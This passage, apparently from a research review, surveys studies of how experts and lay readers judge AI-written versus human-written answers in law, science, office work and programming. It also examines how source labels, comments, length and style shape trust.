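The strongest recent result comes from law. Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had sixteen US contracts professors write questions, answer them, and then judge 2,918 anonymous pairs of answers, one human and one machine. They preferred the machine's answer 75 per cent of the time.

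*The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, a blog post about the study, describes the procedure in more detail. All the professors taught from the same casebook, and their 40 questions were the kind that first-year students ask after class. Some were about what a case or rule says, and others were about a hypothetical dispute or policy. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered them. NotebookLM bases its answers on documents that the user supplies, in this case the casebook. The professors answered questions they had not written, kept their answers brief and generally did no research. When judging, they chose the answer they would rather give to a student.

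All sixteen judges preferred the machines overall, the least keen in 56 per cent of pairs, so the result doesn't depend on a few enthusiasts. If we correct for repeated raters as we did for the software studies, again assuming a correlation of 0.2 between one person's ratings, the 2,918 comparisons are equivalent to about 78 independent ones. The 95 per cent range is then roughly 66 to 85 per cent, still well above half. Judges preferred the machines nearly as often on hypotheticals (73 to 74 per cent) as on recalling cases and code (77 per cent).

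The professors themselves varied enormously. The best won 51 per cent of contests with the machines and the worst 3 per cent. Judges could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning, and they flagged 12 per cent of the human answers and 3.5 per cent of the machines'. One professor's answers drew flags 40 per cent of the time, which raises the suspicion that a single bad writer explains the gap. That isn't so. If the 12 per cent is a plain average over sixteen professors, removing the worst still leaves about 10 per cent:

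(16 × 12.06 − 39.75) / 15 ≈ 10.2

Length doesn't explain the machines' advantage either. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, the researchers matched the machine answers to the human ones in length and structure. This also removed the clue that probably identified ChatGPT most often in the software studies. The researchers then estimated how well measurable features, such as clarity and a confident tone, predicted the judges' choices. These features accounted for only part of the machines' advantage. The rest could come from better legal content or from unmeasured qualities of style.

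The more serious limit is that the professors were answering from memory. For a student who would otherwise catch the professor in the corridor, this is a fair comparison. For a client choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer's researched opinion, it isn't. We can get a feel for how much this matters from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of analysing choices between pairs. It gives every answer a strength, and the odds that a judge prefers one answer to another are the ratio of their strengths. It follows that

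odds(machine over careful answer) = odds(machine over quick answer) / odds(careful answer over quick answer)

A chatbot that beats a professor's quick answers 75 per cent of the time could still have no advantage over the same professor's researched answers. A 75 per cent win rate means odds of 3 to 1. If judges also preferred the researched answer to the quick one three times out of four, the chatbot's odds against the researched answer would be 3/3 = 1, or even. The three out of four is hypothetical, and an hour in the library may add much less than that to an answer about first-year contracts.

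### An hour's work and a day's work

Two other studies gave the human writers more time. In *OpenScholar* (2024), Asai, He and colleagues asked twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to answer research questions with short literature reviews that included citations, which took about an hour each. Sixteen scientists, including those twelve, then compared 108 of these answers with machine-written ones. Nobody judged answers to their own questions.

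OpenScholar is a system that searches a store of 45 million scientific papers, drafts an answer from what it finds, then criticises and revises the draft. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the answers, it won 70 per cent of comparisons and lost 23. A version with a much smaller model won 51 per cent and lost 37. GPT-4o alone, with no access to the papers, won 32 per cent and lost 54. The account of the rating procedure has no mention of hiding the source, and the raters could probably have guessed it anyway because one answer was typically twice as long as the other. *Nature* accepted the work for publication in 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026), but the systems are from 2024.

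*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of office work, set an even higher human standard. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned work from their own jobs into tasks and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other members of the same occupation then ranked unlabelled human and machine versions of 220 tasks. They rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time.

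| | Who rated | Who wrote the human version | Time taken | Length matched | Machine's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar | 6 physicians | Doctors on a forum | Unknown (47 words on average) | No, but similar | No reliable difference |
| Nyarko | 16 law professors | The same professors | Brief, no research | Yes | Won 75% |
| Asai | 16 scientists | 12 doctoral students and postdocs | About an hour | Only in a follow-up test | Won 70%, 51% or 32% |
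| Patwardhan | Professionals in the same job | Professionals, 14 years' experience on average | About 7 hours | No | Best model won or tied 48% |

If we leave out GPT-3, by far the oldest model, the best model's share falls as the human's time rises. I don't think the table alone shows that more time lets people catch up, because the task also changes from row to row. In GDPval, a model had to produce whole files, and it could lose by ignoring an instruction or garbling a slide even if its content was sound. The human also had an advantage there, having set the task and so knowing exactly what was wanted.

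The GDPval scores also date from October 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all seven that OpenAI tested. OpenAI's own models had been improving on the test at a roughly steady rate, so a current model would very probably score above 50%. Careful specialists can still outperform the free versions of chatbots that most people use. In *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability* (2026), a study of scientific writing about eye medicine, the free versions of six systems produced text that was less accurate, organised and thorough than expert-written controls. The researchers acknowledge that paid versions might have done better.

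### How closely the raters looked

GDPval's graders spent more than an hour on each comparison. OpenScholar's spent five minutes. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the human answers averaged 424 words and the two OpenScholar versions' 706 and 1,447. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, the shorter pair takes nearly five minutes just to read:

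(424 + 706) / 240 ≈ 4.7

Reading the longer pair of answers takes almost eight minutes. Scientists who finished in five minutes can't have looked up many citations, though checking GPT-4o's would have been useful. Asai and colleagues checked the papers that GPT-4o cited when it had no access to a library, and found that 79 per cent of those in computer science and 95 per cent of those in biomedicine did not exist. Yet the raters called 70 per cent of its answers useful and preferred nearly a third of them to a scientist's. The researchers read 59 of the raters' explanations and found that 29 per cent mentioned how much an answer covered, while only 9 per cent mentioned citations.

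To test whether the raters simply liked longer answers, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o cut OpenScholar's answers to 50 questions to about 333 words, close to the human average in their data. Raters preferred the short versions or called a tie 75 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the full ones. Length alone therefore explains very little of the result, although a summary of a long answer may still contain more points than a person would think of in an hour.

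The scores in this study also suggest that an answer's rating can depend on the answer shown beside it. The human scores for each pairing can be worked out from the machine's score and its reported difference from the human score. Raters called 84 per cent of the human answers useful when they were paired with GPT-4o's, but only 58 per cent when they were paired with those of the stronger OpenScholar version. On a five-point scale for coverage, the human answers fell from about 4.3 to 3.5, although they were by the same people and to the same 108 questions. Different raters may account for some of the drop, but it seems more likely that the human answers looked thin beside OpenScholar's thorough ones.

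A weak comparison answer distorts the win rate, and it can also raise experts' usefulness ratings for the machine's answer, even on a scale that appears to measure that answer by itself. Shekar and colleagues' raters saw one answer at a time, which reduces this problem.

Appearance can sway experts even when they spend an hour on each comparison. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 came first and stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for accurate calculations and close attention to instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to check its work, inspect its own files as images and avoid padding, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Before that, more than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares, which a client could reasonably have complained about. Presentation is part of the job in many of these occupations, so preferring the better layout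 isn't always a failure of judgement.

The blinding was also imperfect. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but left style and content unchanged, so graders could have noticed the frequent dashes in its own models' answers or Claude's frequent use of the first person. Grok, xAI's model, occasionally gave its own name.

### Scores without a human answer

Experts can also grade machine answers without a human expert's answer beside them. In *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), a panel of specialists wrote 67 questions about high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures that are very cold but warmer than most superconductors need. The cause is still disputed. The specialists scored answers from six AI systems from 0 to 2 on criteria such as balance, evidence and completeness,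 without knowing which system had written which answer.

The two best systems drew only on a collection of 1,726 sources built from the specialists' recommendations. Those that searched the open web tended to mix established theories with speculative ones, and the systems in general often failed to account for later work that had disproved a hypothesis. These faults could seriously mislead a student, but a win rate would not have revealed them, because a system could repeat a disproved theory in every answer and still beat a hurried colleague most of the time. The scores, however, don't show whether a physicist would have preferred a colleague's answer, which might have been biased toward one side in a field with rival camps. All six systems date from December 2024, so their ranking is out of date.

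Good sources made a large difference in this study and in OpenScholar, where GPT-4o won 32 per cent of its comparisons without the papers and the revising procedure and 70 per cent with them. They made no difference in the law study, where NotebookLM won 74.75 per cent of its comparisons with the casebook and Gemini won 75.92 per cent without it. The law researchers suggest that a general model's training may already cover enough first-year contract law, and that searching a long book may add noise. This fits the other two results well, because sources help most when the answer is in papers that few people discuss. Stack Overflow's popular questions are more like first-year contract law, which is widely discussed.

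### Where the professions agree and differ

Law professors, like the Virginia Tech developers, preferred the machine's answers. In both cases the questions were short and familiar, and the machine's answers were mostly sound. Scientists also preferred OpenScholar's answers but turned against plain GPT-4o, much as the Purdue participants turned against GPT-3.5 on harder questions. So programmers aren't the only experts who prefer machine answers, or who stop preferring them when the model isn't capable enough for the questions. No profession in these studies consistently rejected machine answers when they were unlabelled.

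The professions differ in how much their experts agree with each other. Two GDPval graders of the same pair agreed 71 per cent of the time, and OpenScholar's raters had a similar figure of 0.68. An expert's choice in one of these studies therefore depends partly on who was judging. The law professors agreed more than individual taste and a general preference for the AI answers would predict, most clearly on policy questions, where one might have expected the most disagreement. Nyarko and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard.

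That standard means something different in law than in programming. If sixteen professors agree that an answer on contract policy is the better one to give a student, there may be no further fact for them to have missed. But code that sixteen programmers agree is right may still fail when somebody runs it, and a drug dose that nine physicians approve may still be wrong for the patient. Expert preference is closest to correctness in parts of law, which is also where the highest win rate comes from.

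## What changes when people are told who wrote the answer

Many raters in the blind comparisons recognised the machine's answer by its style, so their preferences may reflect their opinion of machines as well as their opinion of the text. Source label experiments separate the two by keeping the text the same and randomly varying what readers are told about who wrote it.

Some researchers avoid false labels and simply disclose the true source to half of the readers. This is more honest, but a chatbot's answer then never appears under a person's name. Disclosure also teaches nothing to a reader who has already guessed the source. If a share *g* of the uninformed readers have guessed correctly, then

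measured change = (1 − *g*) × change among readers who did not know

### A small shift on general questions

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), by researchers at HSE University in Russia, reports an experiment with 846 online participants. Each saw up to five questions from a set of 25. Each question had two answers, and participants chose one. A person had written one answer on Stack Overflow or the general question site Quora, and the other came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. The researchers showed the sources to 401 participants and hid them from the other 445.

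Participants chose the human answer 29 per cent of the time when they didn't know the source and 33 per cent when they did. Even when they knew the source, they picked the AI's answer two times out of three.

The size of the shift is also uncertain. If we assume the same correlation of 0.2 between one person's choices as in the software studies, the 95 per cent range is about zero to seven percentage points. The researchers' own regression, which adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, implies a shift of only about two points, but they calculated its margins of error by grouping participants by gender, which gives far too few groups for the method to work. On the other hand, they didn't record participants' guesses about who wrote each answer. If half of the uninformed choices came from people who had already recognised the AI's answer, the effect of learning the source would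 be about twice as large as measured.

Only two of the 25 questions were about programming (how to undo recent commits in git, and what `yield` does in Python), and the paper doesn't report results for them separately. Disclosure moved people with programming skills roughly seven points further towards the human answer than people without. But two thirds of those who answered the question about programming skills said they had them, so many of them were probably not professionals. The university's own summary, HSE's *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?*, describes the bias as especially pronounced among software developers, but the survey didn't identify developers. The people with programming skills were also mostly judging answers on topics such as vaping, black holes and the best sports team in history.

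### Programmers who knew where the code came from

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, came closer to technical work. They asked 28 people from a university community, mostly students, to repair 12 bugs in three small Java programs. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written the faulty code. The researchers told only half of the participants this. Eleven of the 14 who weren't told said afterwards that they hadn't realised Copilot had written it.

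The informed group fixed 58 per cent of the bugs and the uninformed group 45 per cent, or about 6.9 and 5.4 bugs per person. Informed participants also used the editor's search and navigation tools more (4.6 times per task against 2.8), though that difference could easily be due to chance. They spent about a fifth longer with their eyes fixed on the material and reported more effort on a standard workload questionnaire.

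The 13-point gap in bug fixing narrowly passed the researchers' test for statistical significance, but with only 14 people in each group, that isn't very strong evidence. If one person's results on different bugs have a correlation of 0.2, the 95 per cent range runs from about 6 points in favour of the uninformed group to 32 in favour of the informed one.

It's also unclear why knowing that Copilot wrote the code would have helped. Tang and colleagues suggest that informed participants concentrated on the comments in the code, which had served as Copilot's prompts. But they also report that this group spent more time on code relative to comments, which is evidence against that explanation.

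Every part that participants had to check contained at least one bug, so suspicion was always justified. Someone who distrusts all of Copilot's code will do well on such a task but may waste hours on a project where most of the code is sound. To test whether disclosure improves judgement, the researchers would also have needed to include correct code and count how often people rewrote it unnecessarily.

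Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, labelled human-written code as AI-generated. Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four Python files, adapted from open-source code that predates ChatGPT and Copilot. The researchers marked some passages as generated by a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and rotated the labels so that some reviewers saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without.

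Reviewers looked longer at a passage when it had the label, by about 5 seconds (a third) for one passage of six lines and 15 seconds (60 per cent) for a more complex one of 25 lines. Their eyes moved in jumps of the same length either way, which suggests they weren't reading more closely, although many said they had been more thorough. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the extra time was useful.

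The note also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 reviewers used it. Some treated the prompt as a specification and checked the code against it, and others read it as documentation. Part of the extra time therefore probably went to using the prompt and had little to do with who wrote the code. Khojah and colleagues could have ruled this out by putting the same description in an ordinary comment on the unlabelled passages.

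### From distrusted patches to everyday tools

Before chatbots, researchers studied trust in machine-written code mainly through automated program repair, in which software alters a faulty program until it passes its tests. *Trust in Automated Software Repair* (Ryan, Alarcon and colleagues, 2019) and *Would you fix this code for me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020) examined how the source of a repair affects programmers' trust in it. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020), both found that programmers trusted human repairs more. Alarcon, Walter and colleagues compared human repairs with those of GenProg, an early tool that sometimes deleted working parts of a program, so programmers had some reason to be wary of it.

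Two experiments from 2020 changed the label more directly. Yu Huang and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking while programmers reviewed code, and found that the programmers were less likely to accept changes labelled as machine-written. According to Tang and colleagues, Ian Bertram and colleagues labelled some patches written by repair tools as human work. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers preferred the patches labelled as human for their readability and coding style.

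In these studies, the machine made its changes alone. Today a label more often means that a colleague had help from AI. In 2025 Gai and colleagues reported that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers 9 per cent less competent when the engineers had used AI. The penalty came almost entirely from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. It was 0.46 standard deviations among them and 0.02 among reviewers who had.

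Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, tested whether such a penalty exists where nearly everyone uses AI. They asked 447 Microsoft engineers, 98 per cent of whom used AI to write code, to review the same four pieces of code. The description of each piece stated, at random, either that AI had helped to generate the code or that it hadn't. Stating that AI had helped lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent range from a penalty of 0.13 to a bonus of 0.06. Gai's result would be about 0.28 on the same scale.

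These engineers did respond to job titles. When the supposed author was a senior "Principal" engineer rather than a "Level 1" engineer, they rated the author as more competent, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the identical code as better, more readable and more secure. In an earlier study by Yabesi and colleagues, a similar senior or junior label changed where 37 students looked but not what they decided. Butler and colleagues think job titles matter more to people who work in a company hierarchy, which seems plausible.

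### Labels that people miss or don't believe

Butler and colleagues didn't check how many engineers noticed the AI line. Comments left after a review mentioned AI more often when the line disclosed AI use (28 of 238 comments against 7 of 236), so at least some people did. A label can only work as intended on readers who notice it and believe it. If *b* is the share who do, the average effect in the whole group is

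average effect = *b* × effect on believers + (1 − *b*) × effect on everyone else

In the simplest case, a label has no effect on people who miss or reject it, so the measured effect is the effect on believers multiplied by *b*, the share of people who believe the label. Butler's results allow a penalty of at most 0.13, so they rule out one as large as Gai's 0.28 only if at least 46 per cent of the engineers took in the line (0.13 / 0.28 ≈ 0.46). That seems likely, since the line took up much of a short description.

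Disbelief can do more damage than inattention. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 online participants a tutorial in programming simple graphics. All were beginners or had only introductory experience. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback on their code, but the researchers told 50 people that it came from a human teaching assistant. They told the rest that it came from AI, and made half of those wait a minute for each piece of feedback, as the "human" group did.

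At the end, 23 of the 50 people in the "human" group (46 per cent) said they didn't believe that a human had written the feedback. They had written shorter and simpler programs than people who knew that it came from an AI and had waited just as long. The believers had spent more time on each part of the tutorial than those same AI users, 948 seconds against 741. (That difference didn't pass the stricter threshold that the researchers had set in advance to allow for testing several outcomes.)

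Morris and Maes left the disbelievers out of their main comparison. If we put them back, using the sizes of the differences in standard deviations, the effect of the human label on time almost vanishes:

0.54 × 0.61 − 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.01

For the complexity of the programs, the same sum gives about −0.24, so the human label may have done slightly more harm than good.

It is safer to compare all participants as assigned, and report the rate of belief alongside, than to leave out the disbelievers. Disbelievers didn't receive the treatment as intended, but excluding them can bias the comparison because only the labels were assigned at random, not belief in them. If the label had no effect, but people who were enjoying the tutorial were readier to believe in the assistant, the believers would still have spent more time than the AI group and the disbelievers less. The two subgroups looked alike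 on experience, age and attitudes to AI beforehand, which helps a little, but with 27 and 23 people only large differences would have shown.

Many readers would also see through a human label on a chatbot's answer to a Stack Overflow question, since participants in the Purdue and Xu studies recognised such answers more than 80 per cent of the time. Some readers might resent the label. Showing only code would help, as it would in a blind comparison. Truthful labels also avoid the problem. In Morris and Maes's AI groups, belief in the label averaged 4.45 out of 5.

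### Do experts discount machine advice more than novices?

*Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that lay people making numerical estimates gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on the algorithm than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

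The professionals didn't necessarily prefer human advice, since people who are confident in their own judgement may discount everyone's. To show that experts are harder on machines than novices are, a researcher has to give both groups the same advice under both a human and a machine label, and see whether the label makes a bigger difference to the experts. Written answers also differ from forecasts, which are just numbers, because they contain reasons that an expert can check.

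Newer evidence doesn't show a consistent expert penalty. Logg's result is consistent with the larger shift among people with programming skills in the HSE experiment and with the harsher scoring by three physicians who knew which answers were GPT-3's. But Butler's engineers, who are at least as expert as either group, showed no detectable penalty. Gai's results suggest that experience using AI matters more than job experience, though early adopters may have had a higher opinion of AI to begin with.

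In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied 69 readers trained in machine learning, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. They read research paper abstracts written by a person, edited by a model, or written entirely by a model. Half of the readers were told how each abstract had been produced. The others had to guess, and did no better than chance.

| Trust (−2 to 2) | Source hidden | Source disclosed |
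|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, model-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Model-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Disclosure didn't reduce trust in any kind of abstract, and Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness itself builds trust. But the model's abstracts scored slightly above the human ones when the source was hidden and 0.23 below them when it was disclosed. Disclosure may have made readers more generous to every kind of abstract except those with no human author. The researchers didn't test this change in the gap, and with so few readers it could be noise. Still, a steady score for labelled AI text doesn't rule out a penalty if the score for human text rises.

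### Prejudice, or a sensible guess about errors?

Suppose that a label does make experts rate an answer lower. They may simply dislike machines. But the label may also tell them something useful, because an expert who has read an answer and found no fault still has to consider the chance that she missed one. That chance depends on how often the source is wrong. If *e* is the source's error rate, *m* is her missed-error rate and *a* is the share of correct answers that she accepts, then

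chance that an accepted answer is wrong = *em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)*a*)

In the Purdue study, readers accepted 39 per cent of wrong answers (*m* = 0.39). If we assume they accept 90 per cent of correct ones (*a* = 0.9), an accepted answer from a person who is wrong 10 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. For a machine that is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the chance is 22 per cent, so it is sensible to trust its answer less or to run it before using it. If the machine's error rate falls to 4 per cent, the chance drops to 2 per cent, and the label should raise the reader's trust. Distrust that was reasonable for GPT-3.5 can therefore become a prejudice if readers don't update it as models improve.

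Khojah's interviews somewhat support the sensible reading. Twelve of the 32 reviewers changed what they looked for when they saw the label, based on the mistakes they expected. Those who distrusted AI concentrated on its logic, while those who trusted it more looked at style and consistency. Tang's participants also expected Copilot to be good at syntax and weaker at logic.

Bertram's results are harder to explain this way. A reader can see for herself how readable a patch is, so the author's error rate should make no difference to that rating. The same goes for a finding by Schilke and Reimann, who ran 13 experiments on people who disclose their use of AI. Readers trusted them less even when the AI had only done the proofreading. (This was trust in a person, though, and readers might reasonably suspect that someone who admits to a little help had more.)

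An apparent penalty for text labelled as a machine's can also be a bonus for text labelled as a person's. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 American lay people to rate the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Each person saw all the comments under the same label or with no label. Ratings differed widely across these conditions for the fallacious comments but were similar for the sound ones.

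| Label | Logic of fallacious comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Nahar and colleagues included a group that saw no label, and comparison with that group shows that the human label made people more lenient towards bad arguments, while the AI label did no harm. Without that group, the 0.8-point difference between the human and AI labels would have looked like a penalty for AI. People who saw either of the mainly human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked less. An argument contains the same fallacy whoever wrote it, so this leniency is hard to defend as a use of information. These studies did not test whether experts are as lenient towards a wrong technical answer with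 a colleague's name on it.

A better experiment would vary the author and the error rate separately. Programmers would see answers labelled as coming from a person or an AI, with a track record of being wrong 4 or 40 per cent of the time. If they use the label as evidence about errors, their trust should follow the track record and the author should make little difference. If they trust a person more than an AI with the same error rate, that would point to prejudice. They might not believe a stated record, so it would be better to let them learn it from practice questions with the correct answers shown afterwards. The experiment would also need a group that sees no label, to show whether the AI label lowers trust or the human label raises it. It would need both correct and wrong answers to show whether a label makes people check better or just reject more.

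Another approach is to let readers verify an answer completely, for example by giving them thorough tests and the results. The missed-error rate *m* and the chance of a hidden error then both fall close to zero, whoever wrote the answer. If experts still marked down the machine's answer, they would need some other reason, such as concern about maintaining the code later.

Butler and colleagues may already have some of the data for this. Three of their four pieces of code contained planted bugs, which gives 1,341 reviews of faulty code with the AI line assigned at random. They report that the AI line made no difference to how many comments the engineers left. Counting the planted bugs those comments identified would show whether the line helped engineers find more of them.

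## Which features of an answer win acceptance

The label experiments kept the text the same and changed who readers believed had written it. To learn which features of the text win readers over, researchers have either compared readers' ratings with their choices or changed one feature of an answer and observed the effect. The first method is easier, but people often read too much into its results.

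### Readability, informativeness and correctness at Virginia Tech

The 30 Java developers in the Virginia Tech study rated each pair of answers before choosing one. Kabir and colleagues then calculated how strongly each rating was associated with the choice.

| Developers' rating | Correlation with choosing ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer is more informative | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT's answer is more readable | 0.70 |
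| ChatGPT's answer is correct | 0.26 |
| The human answer is correct | −0.27 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together:

*r* = average of (*x* − mean of *x*)(*y* − mean of *y*) / (standard deviation of *x* × standard deviation of *y*)

The correlation coefficient is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one variable that is explained by its straight-line relation with the other. That share is 49 per cent for readability and 7 per cent for the correctness of ChatGPT's answer.

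The researchers conclude that readability and informativeness, but not correctness, were the main influences on developers' preferences. These numbers can't establish that conclusion, which would be alarming if true.

Developers often had to choose on grounds other than correctness because they thought both answers were right. They marked 231 ChatGPT answers and 206 human ones as correct across 300 pairs, so they must have considered both answers correct in at least 137 pairs (231 + 206 − 300). By majority vote, 30 of the 32 ChatGPT answers were correct. Kabir and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the weak link between correctness and developers' choices.

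An invented example shows how misleading the result can be. Developers choose between a ChatGPT answer and a human answer in 100 pairs. Both answers are correct in 80 pairs, only ChatGPT's in 10, and only the human's in the other 10. The developers always choose a correct answer over a wrong one and go by readability only when both are correct. If each side is more readable half of the time, their choices have a correlation of 0.80 with readability and only 0.33 with the correctness of ChatGPT's answer. These correlations are close to the pattern at Virginia Tech, even though the developers in the example put correctness first.

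The ratings also differ in kind, since developers compared the two answers directly for readability and informativeness but judged the correctness of each one separately. A choice between two answers will naturally follow a comparison more closely than it follows a verdict on one of them. If a developer's two verdicts were unrelated, the difference between them would have a correlation with preference of about

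(0.26 + 0.27) / √2 ≈ 0.37

This is still well below 0.70, but it is no longer negligible. (The researchers also ran an analysis of variance on the two verdicts and found no significant effect, which is hard to square with two correlations that were each very unlikely to be chance.)

The same person gave all five ratings of a pair at one sitting. Someone who simply likes an answer may call it readable, informative and preferable without considering each question separately, which psychologists call a halo effect. The last question on the form asked developers to choose "considering all factors mentioned above", which encouraged them to be consistent. Readability and informativeness correlated at 0.73, about as strongly as either did with preference. We would expect three nearly equal correlations if a single general impression lay behind all three ratings. If we hold informativeness constant,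 the correlation between readability and preference falls from 0.70 to about 0.36.

Finally, the correctness ratings measure whether developers thought an answer was correct. The researchers had found none of the answers fundamentally wrong, so the study could hardly test whether developers preferred answers that were actually correct. A clear explanation may also have made an answer seem correct, so the correctness ratings may partly reflect readability. The correlations are good evidence that developers preferred answers they found clear and complete, but not evidence that they would choose a clear wrong answer over a poorly written correct one.

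### ChatGPT's wording and what readers said about it

Perceived readability is only an impression, but Kabir and colleagues at Purdue measured how the texts differed. They compared ChatGPT's answers to 2,000 Stack Overflow questions with the human answers, using LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as emotion and reasoning.

| Feature of wording | ChatGPT compared with human answers |
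|---|---|
| Analytic style | +21% |
| Confident, influential style ("clout") | +13% |
| Words of cause, such as "because" | +24% |
| Tentative words, such as "perhaps" | −10% |
| Words of negative emotion | −34% |
| Informal language | −54% |

Words of certainty, such as "always", were about equally common in ChatGPT's answers and the human ones, so ChatGPT's more confident style seems to come more from leaving out hedges and chatty asides than from making bold claims. The human answers also contained more words about risk, which the researchers interpret as more frequent warnings about side effects. A reader could easily find an answer without these warnings more convincing, even though it is less useful.

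The difference in negative words is large only in relative terms. A second program, which classified the sentiment of whole answers, rated only 21 of the 2,000 human answers and two of ChatGPT's as negative. These answers contained very little of the rudeness that Stack Overflow has a reputation for, so ChatGPT's polite answers can't often have been competing with openly hostile ones.

Nobody rated these 2,000 pairs, so the word counts describe how GPT-3.5 wrote in 2023 but don't show whether readers cared. Some evidence that they did comes from the Purdue user study, whose 12 participants explained their preferences in interviews straight after the test. Ten mentioned correctness, eight mentioned the quality of the answer (such as being concise or complete), six mentioned how insightful it was, six mentioned its language and five mentioned its formatting. Of the six who mentioned language,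 four preferred ChatGPT's polite, structured prose and two preferred the casual style of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

People's explanations of their own choices aren't reliable evidence of causes, and people may cite correctness because it sounds respectable to a researcher. But participants also explained why they had missed errors. Seven said they had believed a wrong answer because ChatGPT's explanations were logical and its solutions were complete and readable. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing the errors.

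These two sets of reasons are consistent if the participants wanted a correct answer and took a good explanation as a sign of one. That inference is sensible with human authors, since a person who explains a solution well usually understands it. It is less safe with a language model, which can explain a wrong solution as smoothly as a right one. If this account is right, it is a mistake to ask whether readers care more about style or correctness, because style affects what they believe to be correct.

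### Comments in the code

*The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* reports an experiment that varied one feature of programming answers, the comments in their code. The researchers built a simulated Stack Overflow page with three Python questions, such as how to write a guessing game, and three working answers to each. Each answer could appear with no comments, with short comments at the ends of lines (inline comments), or with comments on their own lines (block comments). The researchers rotated these versions at random, so differences in the code itself should average out.

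The 91 participants came mostly from a university mailing list, LinkedIn and the researchers' own contacts. The researchers classed 61 of them as experts, meaning they had programmed for at least two years. Participants rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 7.

| Average helpfulness (1–7) | No comments | Inline comments | Block comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4.07 | 4.70 | 5.60 |
| Experts | 4.39 | 5.10 | 5.48 |

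The paper's headline estimates, gains of 1.51 points for block comments and 0.62 for inline ones, are for novices because of how the statistical model is set up. For experts, the gains were about 1.09 and 0.71 points, or roughly 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations. These are still large effects for a change that doesn't alter the program's behaviour.

Neither an answer's position on the page nor its visible score of 10, 3 or 0 made a detectable difference. This conflicts with earlier research in which scores and similar signals influenced which code people chose. The participants had only three answers to read and had to rate all of them, so they had little need for a shortcut. Someone skimming fifteen answers at work might well rely on the scores.

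The experiment also shows that stated reasons can be unreliable. Participants rated the answers with block comments as clearly more helpful, but when asked afterwards which elements mattered to them, they gave inline and block comments similar importance.

Block comments are usually longer as well as placed differently. In the guessing game, for instance, they explained what Python's `random` module does before the program imported it. The benefit may therefore come from having more explanation, wherever it appears. Participants also rated helpfulness without having to use the code, and every answer worked, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a well-commented wrong answer would have had the same advantage.

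### Length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that did include wrong answers. Three language models answered short trivia questions and multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics. They were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, because the researchers had deliberately included questions on which the models were unsure. In the main experiment on wording, 179 members of the public in the United States, most of whom lacked specialist knowledge, each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

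Each answer came in one of three lengths. The shortest just stated the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones 64 to 115. People were more confident in the short explanations than in the bare answers, and more confident still in the long ones. The data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence over short ones as if they made no difference, and for short explanations against bare answers the ratio was over 100. (These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence and not the size of the effect.)

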